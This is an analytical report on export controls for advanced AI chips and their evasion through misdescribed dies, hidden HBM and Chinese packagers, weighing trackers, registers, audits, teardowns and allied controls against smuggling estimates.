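By 9 December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law but had not passed. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House had put it in the final version of the annual defence bill, along with two other export control bills, and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that a senior House Republican had released the text of more than 4,000 pages the day before. The measure could still be removed. In 2025, Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that got a similar measure removed from the defence package. If the final text keeps the one-year deadline of the earlier versions, the Commerce Department would have until about the end of 2027 to impose the requirement.

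The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argues that a built-in security mechanism could give attackers a way in. It compares the idea to the Clipper chip, a US government encryption chip of the 1990s that officials could unlock and that almost nobody adopted. It also argues that users can fool some location methods and that nobody has tested the technology at scale. However, Newsroom America relays a November 2026 report by MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that the tracking requirements were technically achievable. Nvidia had little reason to say so if it was untrue, but the trackers could still be insecure even if they are feasible.

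### Why a location check does nothing about a bare die

One kind of location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a chip there needs at least about 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. The owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the key and answering from another machine.

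The location check works only on a finished processor with power, a network connection and software that answers the server. The designer must also have put the key in the chip and want to know where the chip is. A bare die has no power or network connection, and a buyer who packages it decides what software it then runs and which servers it contacts. Huawei had no reason to let its Ascend processors report their position to anyone outside the company.

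Requiring the circuit in the die itself would not have solved this in the Sophgo case, because Sophgo, as the nominal designer, would have held the keys. TSMC might have confirmed from the layout that the circuit was there, if the contract allowed it to look, but could not have ensured that the finished product used the circuit.

A misdescribed die may not fall under the bill. The 2025 text published by the House Select Committee on China covers chips classified under 3A090 or 3A001.z, a related entry on the control list, so a customer who claims that a die is too weak for 3A090 is also claiming that it needs no security mechanism. The foundry rule's presumption would bring many such dies back under 3A090.a. But the exporter would then have to consider whether they need a licence, and a review of the licence application would do more good than a tracker.

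BIS controls HBM as 3A090.c, so the definition in the 2025 text, read literally, covers a bare memory stack, even though the stack cannot respond to a server. If an exporter instead classifies a package containing HBM as a weak processor, neither the processor nor the memory needs a mechanism. Even a tracker in that processor would be of little use after a workshop had removed the memory and discarded the processor.

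Another provision would require companies that make, sell or transfer advanced AI chips to give the Commerce Department information on request, even if they need no licence, according to the Congressional Budget Office. The budget office expects companies to have this information at hand. This provision could be more useful for the back end, because BIS could ask a packager how many dies it received and what it built with them. BIS would find it easier to enforce such a request against a company with US operations than against a small plant in Asia.

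### A register from wafer to package

A register of dies would track chips from an earlier stage than a location check. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, Cankaya argues that TSMC very probably has a record of every AI chip it has made. Cankaya infers this from the standard industry practice of fusing an identifier into each die, not from a statement by TSMC. Because TSMC is in neither the United States nor China, both countries might accept its record.

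Tracking dies through assembly, packaging and testing would require other companies to add to this record. The packager would enter which dies and memory stacks went into each package and which dies it scrapped, and the designer would enter the buyer. A regulator could then look for dies that had left the foundry but were recorded as neither packaged nor scrapped.

In the Sophgo case, TSMC's entries in the register would have been accurate and raised no suspicion, because they would have shown real dies made for an existing customer. The warning would have come later, when millions of dies had shipped and no packages had been recorded. Sophgo could have explained the delay by claiming to keep a die bank, or it could have recorded packages that did not exist. The register would therefore need a time limit for unpackaged dies and some inspection of the declared stock.

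A register would be better at exposing hidden memory, provided it included memory stacks. A package of the kind Faraday allegedly shipped would appear as expensive HBM stacks beside a cheap 16-nanometre die. Even if the entry were accurate, an official could notice the odd combination and ask who was buying it.

Companies are likely to object that a register would reveal their volumes, yields and customers. The task force behind the T23 tracing standard left such details out of its codes for this reason. Companies could instead keep their own records and report only unmatched dies and unusual combinations to the regulator, but the regulator would then have to trust them to find these. Chinese packagers would have little reason to take part, but the foundry could refuse to send wafers to a plant outside the register, as TSMC reportedly already does with plants in China.

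### Audits of yield and scrap

There seems to be no detailed public proposal for auditing the yield and scrap of packagers that handle logic dies. For HBM, BIS's December 2024 licence exception requires the exporter to resolve any difference of more than 1% between the number of stacks it sent and the number it got back. An audit of logic dies on the same model would compare the number a packager received with the number in finished packages, scrap and stock.

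Suppose a packager receives 1 million dies, puts one in each of 720,000 packages, rejects 240,000 and still holds 30,000. That accounts for 990,000 dies, so 10,000, or 1%, are missing. The auditor would also have to retest some of the rejects, in case the packager has listed good dies among them.

The tolerance for unaccounted-for dies should be lower for logic than for memory. In an order as large as Sophgo's, estimated at 2.9 million dies, 1% would be 29,000, enough to begin assembling 14,500 Ascend 910Cs. Wafer maps and fused codes should make it possible to account for nearly every die.

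The March 2026 text of the Chip Security Act, as quoted by Rehman, refers to audits "at the end-user's approved destination", which usually means a data centre rather than a packaging plant. An auditor there can find out whether servers have gone missing, but not whether a packager made too many chips or sold its rejects. To detect that, BIS would have to send auditors to packaging plants as well. It already requires new applicants for its list of approved OSATs to accept on-site reviews.

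Packagers could object that yield figures belong to their customers and that audits would interrupt production. An independent auditor could limit both problems by reporting only discrepancies and checking scrap before its scheduled destruction. The audits would still do little about either known pattern of diversion. Sophgo's dies went to an unidentified packager, which no US auditor was likely to visit, and the packages in the Faraday allegation would have contained every stack on the invoice. Audits would mainly deter packagers from stealing from honest designers.

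### Routine teardowns

Taking chips apart has produced better evidence than any other method. A private firm's teardown in October 2024 exposed the Sophgo dies, and later teardowns confirmed that Huawei was still using them. So far, much of this work has depended on what commercial laboratories choose to examine. BIS could instead regularly buy suspect products, take them apart, and require foundries to compare the results with their order records.

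The samples need not be large. If one processor in ten contained a foreign die, opening 30 randomly chosen processors would give a 96% chance of finding at least one such die. Getting a random sample would be harder, because Huawei sells many of its processors inside large systems. Smuggled Nvidia chips are sold more openly. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers who stated their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing, although these claims are unreliable.

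Teardowns detect diversion only after it has happened, and the one that exposed Sophgo's dies could not bring back those already in China. Regular teardowns could shorten the delay and deter the same foundry's future customers from diverting dies, since they would know that a die's design can identify the order it came from.

Taiwanese or South Korean officials could check for hidden memory before export by tearing down a sample from a shipment of processors with HBM. They could run the logic die to see what it can do and check how firmly the memory is attached. This would destroy a few packages but could prevent the export of thousands. It would also answer the questions that remain open in the Faraday case. Exporters of legitimate products would lose samples and time, so officials would do best to reserve the test for packages in which the memory is worth far more than the logic.

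### Rewards for informants and more staff for BIS

In 2025, Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report export violations a share of the resulting fines. This approach suits assembly, packaging and testing, where a few people, such as the staff who assembled TSMC's dies into Ascend processors, can see violations that are not apparent from the documents.

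An informant's hypothetical 10% share of a $1 billion fine would be $100 million, enough to outweigh the risk to almost anyone's career. But a worker in a Chinese plant could face prosecution at home, and BIS can't collect much from a shell company with no assets. BIS would more likely fine a foundry or packager in an allied country, so that company's employees would have the most to gain. In the Faraday case, an informant might have received nothing, because BIS could not have fined anyone if the shipments were legal. Rewards also attract false tips, which someone would have to read even though BIS would pay only for successful ones.

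More staff at BIS would help with most of these proposals. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the Chip Security Act alone would add work for the equivalent of 10 full-time employees there, at an average of $240,000 each per year, for a total of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That is far less than the roughly $500 million that SemiAnalysis estimates Sophgo's wafers cost, but Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. If Congress adds the duties without the money, BIS will have to take people away from other work, such as reading the foundries' quarterly reports.

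The estimate covers only this bill, not the staff BIS would need to inspect packagers or investigate front companies abroad. Extra investigators could have looked into Sophgo's orders only if something had drawn attention to those orders. In cases of hidden memory, they could follow leads such as the jump in CoAsia's revenue, but might still conclude that no one had broken the law.

### Matching controls in Taiwan and South Korea

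BIS has jurisdiction over chips made in Taiwan and South Korea, but no police powers there. If those governments imposed the same controls under their own laws, their customs officers could hold a shipment and their prosecutors could demand a packager's records. Patel and colleagues consider cooperation with South Korea especially important because of the amount of memory it makes and Samsung's past sales to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) also urged Washington to align its controls with those of other key supplier nations so that US companies could compete on equal terms.

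When allies adopt export controls at different times, buyers can turn to the slower countries, as has happened with chipmaking equipment. Patel and colleagues write that Japan and the Netherlands often match new US equipment controls about six months later or not at all. In the meantime, Chinese companies place rush orders with Japanese suppliers while US suppliers are shut out. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands matches the US control on re-exports, so restricted machines can also reach China through a third country.

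South Korea could have stopped Samsung's rush of HBM shipments before the US compliance date by matching the US controls with its own licence requirement, effective immediately. But Samsung would have lost the sales, and South Korea would have risked Chinese retaliation. The United States could also have acted alone by shortening its grace period.

If Taiwan and South Korea copied the US rule on memory hidden in packages, they would also copy its exclusion for packages whose dominant function is processing. They could instead require a licence based on the amount of HBM in a package. Exporters could then no longer rely on that exclusion, but ordinary processors would require more licence applications.

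Matching controls help less against misdescribed dies. Taiwan added Huawei and the foundry SMIC to its own list of restricted organisations in June 2025, which gives its prosecutors grounds to act against a company that knowingly supplies them. But a front company can deceive Taiwanese officials as easily as American ones. Taiwan can, however, investigate suspected violations faster, because the foundry, its records and often the packager are on the island.

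The defence bill includes the MATCH Act, which aims to make allies restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chris McGuire, the former US official who had criticised BIS's May guidance, told Shepardson and Freifeld that Congress had softened the bill, but that it would still require a ban on using US technology in exports of several critical machines that China can now buy. The defence bill would also block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Neither measure deals directly with dies or memory on their way to a packager.

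### AMD's former plants and Tongfu

Even a perfect system of checks in Taiwan and South Korea would not cover China's large packaging industry, part of which grew out of an American business. In April 2016, the US chip designer AMD sold 85% of its only two packaging plants to affiliates of the Chinese packager Tongfu for about $371 million. The plants are in Suzhou, near Shanghai, and Penang, in Malaysia. *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Wilcox, 2026) found that China's main state fund for the chip industry provided about three quarters of the capital. The US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks did not examine the deal, because packaging then looked like routine, low-margin work.

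AMD also gave the two plants a licence to the packaging technology they were using. According to Tongfu's filing with the Chinese securities regulator, the licence is free, permanent and irrevocable. It applies only at the two plants but allows them to work for any customer, and it would remain in force if AMD sold its remaining 15% stake.

This know-how differs from the methods used to assemble today's AI processors. TSMC, not Tongfu, packages AMD's MI300X, an AI processor that needs advanced packaging. Wilcox argues that the licence covers basic processes that a packager must master before advanced ones. That is plausible, but other Chinese packagers are also moving to advanced packaging without an AMD licence, so it is hard to say how much difference the deal made.

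The evidence of a link to Huawei is suggestive but incomplete. A passage about the former AMD plants in Tongfu's filing names HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design subsidiary, as an important customer. Wilcox found no later filing that shows whether Tongfu has used AMD's technology for other customers. Tongfu has declined to tell investors whether the Penang plant packages Ascend processors.

Wilcox concludes that US rules cannot reach this technology. Export controls govern the movement of goods and know-how, and this know-how moved nine years before BIS began listing approved packagers. Punishing Tongfu now would also hurt AMD, which bought $1.5 billion of services from the joint venture in the first nine months of 2025, 25% more than a year earlier. Wilcox thinks no other supplier could take on that volume.

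The argument holds for the technology but not for everything that passes through the plants. Tongfu's right to use AMD's methods does not entitle it to receive any die it likes. A TSMC-made die remains under US jurisdiction in Penang, and nobody can lawfully pass it to Huawei there without a licence. An approved designer such as AMD can vouch for its own chips if they fall outside 3A090.a, whoever packages them, so Wilcox is also wrong to write that any shipment of advanced chips through an unapproved packager needs a licence. This exception helps explain how the trade can continue.

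BIS has some chance of getting an inspector into Penang, but almost none of getting one into Suzhou. Malaysia has no security review of foreign investment, which makes it attractive to Chinese companies, but it does respond to American pressure. In May 2025, it withdrew an announcement about hosting Huawei's Ascend processors within 24 hours of making it.

### What Chinese packagers still need

Tongfu is one of many Chinese companies moving into advanced packaging. *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs* (Li, 2026) reported in September that the effort had spread from the largest packagers to specialist firms and start-ups, and that these companies were increasingly aiming at AI chips. A buyer with diverted dies therefore has more places to take them, though the number of companies doesn't show how many good packages they can make. Adding one or two packagers to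 the Entity List would also achieve less than it once would have.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, by Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch, attributes this growth partly to the controls. Chinese companies cannot buy the best lithography machines, so they try to get more performance by combining dies made with older machines. The equipment makers Applied Materials and Onto Innovation funded the paper, and both would benefit from looser controls. But Huawei's 910C, which combines two dies, shows that the incentive the paper describes is real.

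Combining dies still requires a supply of them, however, and controls still have some effect on that supply. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, equipment controls have kept SMIC at the 7-nanometre generation. The council calculates that even if Huawei's output rose from 800,000 processors in 2025 to 4 million in 2027, it would produce only about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in the first year and 2% in the last. The council calls these output assumptions very aggressive, but the 2025 figure is almost exactly what SemiAnalysis forecast. The falling share also depends on Nvidia's output of computing power growing roughly tenfold in two years, so it reflects Nvidia's expansion as much as any limit on Huawei.

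Export controls can also restrict high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is hard to make partly because of its packaging. Manufacturers must etch vertical channels through the memory dies, fill them with metal, and stack and bond the dies precisely. Patel and colleagues report that the Chinese packagers JCET and Tongfu were building capacity for these steps, using memory wafers from CXMT. Controls that name only CXMT would therefore miss part of the process. Patel and colleagues recommend restricting the equipment for China as a whole.

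Equipment controls also have weaknesses. The United States restricts the advanced bonding machines that South Korea's Hanmi makes for newer HBM, but Patel and colleagues think older machines can do the same work more slowly at little extra cost. CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, and Japanese suppliers could still sell it leading equipment for the vertical channels in 2025. The restrictions seem more likely to delay Chinese HBM than to prevent it, and a delay is most useful while China's stock of foreign memory is running out.

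Sources disagree about which shortage matters most. Wilcox cites a March 2026 Chinese securities report that named packaging capacity as the main limit on AI computing, whereas SemiAnalysis blames memory. Brokers have a reason to promote packaging companies, and SemiAnalysis was arguing for memory controls. The two accounts also overlap, because stacking HBM is a form of advanced packaging. A Chinese packager that can join dies but has no good memory to put beside them gains little from a diverted die, so controls on HBM also limit the value of dies already in China.

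### How diverted dies compare with smuggled processors

Most estimates of AI chip smuggling cover finished Nvidia processors and servers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives its estimates in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. It combines an estimate based on alleged cases of chips leaving lawful supply chains with one based on reports of sellers in China. The alleged cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, of which the cases involving Super Micro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed account for about 252,000. Neither of those two cases has been proved in court, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

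The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is detected, although a note in the same report puts the upper figure at 60%. It compares its result with CNAS's estimate for 2024 and a later estimate by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, who built on the CNAS figure.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
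| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Zakaria | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three are not independent, since Epoch AI also modelled its resale estimate on the work by CNAS. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, from September 2026, uses trade records instead. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though differences in how the two countries record trade could explain some of it.

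The diverted dies represented computing power on a similar scale to that of smuggled processors. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and each Ascend compute die about 6,250, so one die equals roughly 0.4 of an H100 on paper. If Huawei turned the 2.9 million dies into 800,000 910Bs and 790,000 working 910Cs, they would provide about 940,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggled processors. In practice the dies probably provided less, because Nvidia's software is better and some dies may not have been in working processors by the end of 2025.

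Adding the 940,000 to the 660,000 would not give a valid total for China's illegal computing power. The first figure is calculated for a particular mix of products and packaging losses, as if Huawei had used every die. The second is the middle of a wide range that includes an allowance for undetected cases. HBM stacks can't be added either, because they do no computing themselves and many went into the same processors as the dies.

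The same dies could also be counted twice. Epoch AI states that 300,000 H100-equivalents would be about a quarter of what China imported legally or made at home, which puts that total at around 1.2 million. On SemiAnalysis's shipment figures, Huawei's processors would account for about 780,000 of these. Epoch AI probably counts those processors as domestic production, in which case its total for legal imports and domestic production already includes most of the TSMC dies.

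Diverted parts are also harder to find in trade data than diverted servers. A server that enters China from Malaysia can leave a record in both countries, and a mismatch between them is a clue. A misdescribed die or a memory stack inside a weak processor can appear in both countries' records under the same ordinary description, leaving no mismatch. Kozlowskyj expects smugglers to move from finished hardware to components as enforcement tightens. If they do, estimates based on missing servers and marketplace listings will capture less of the trade.
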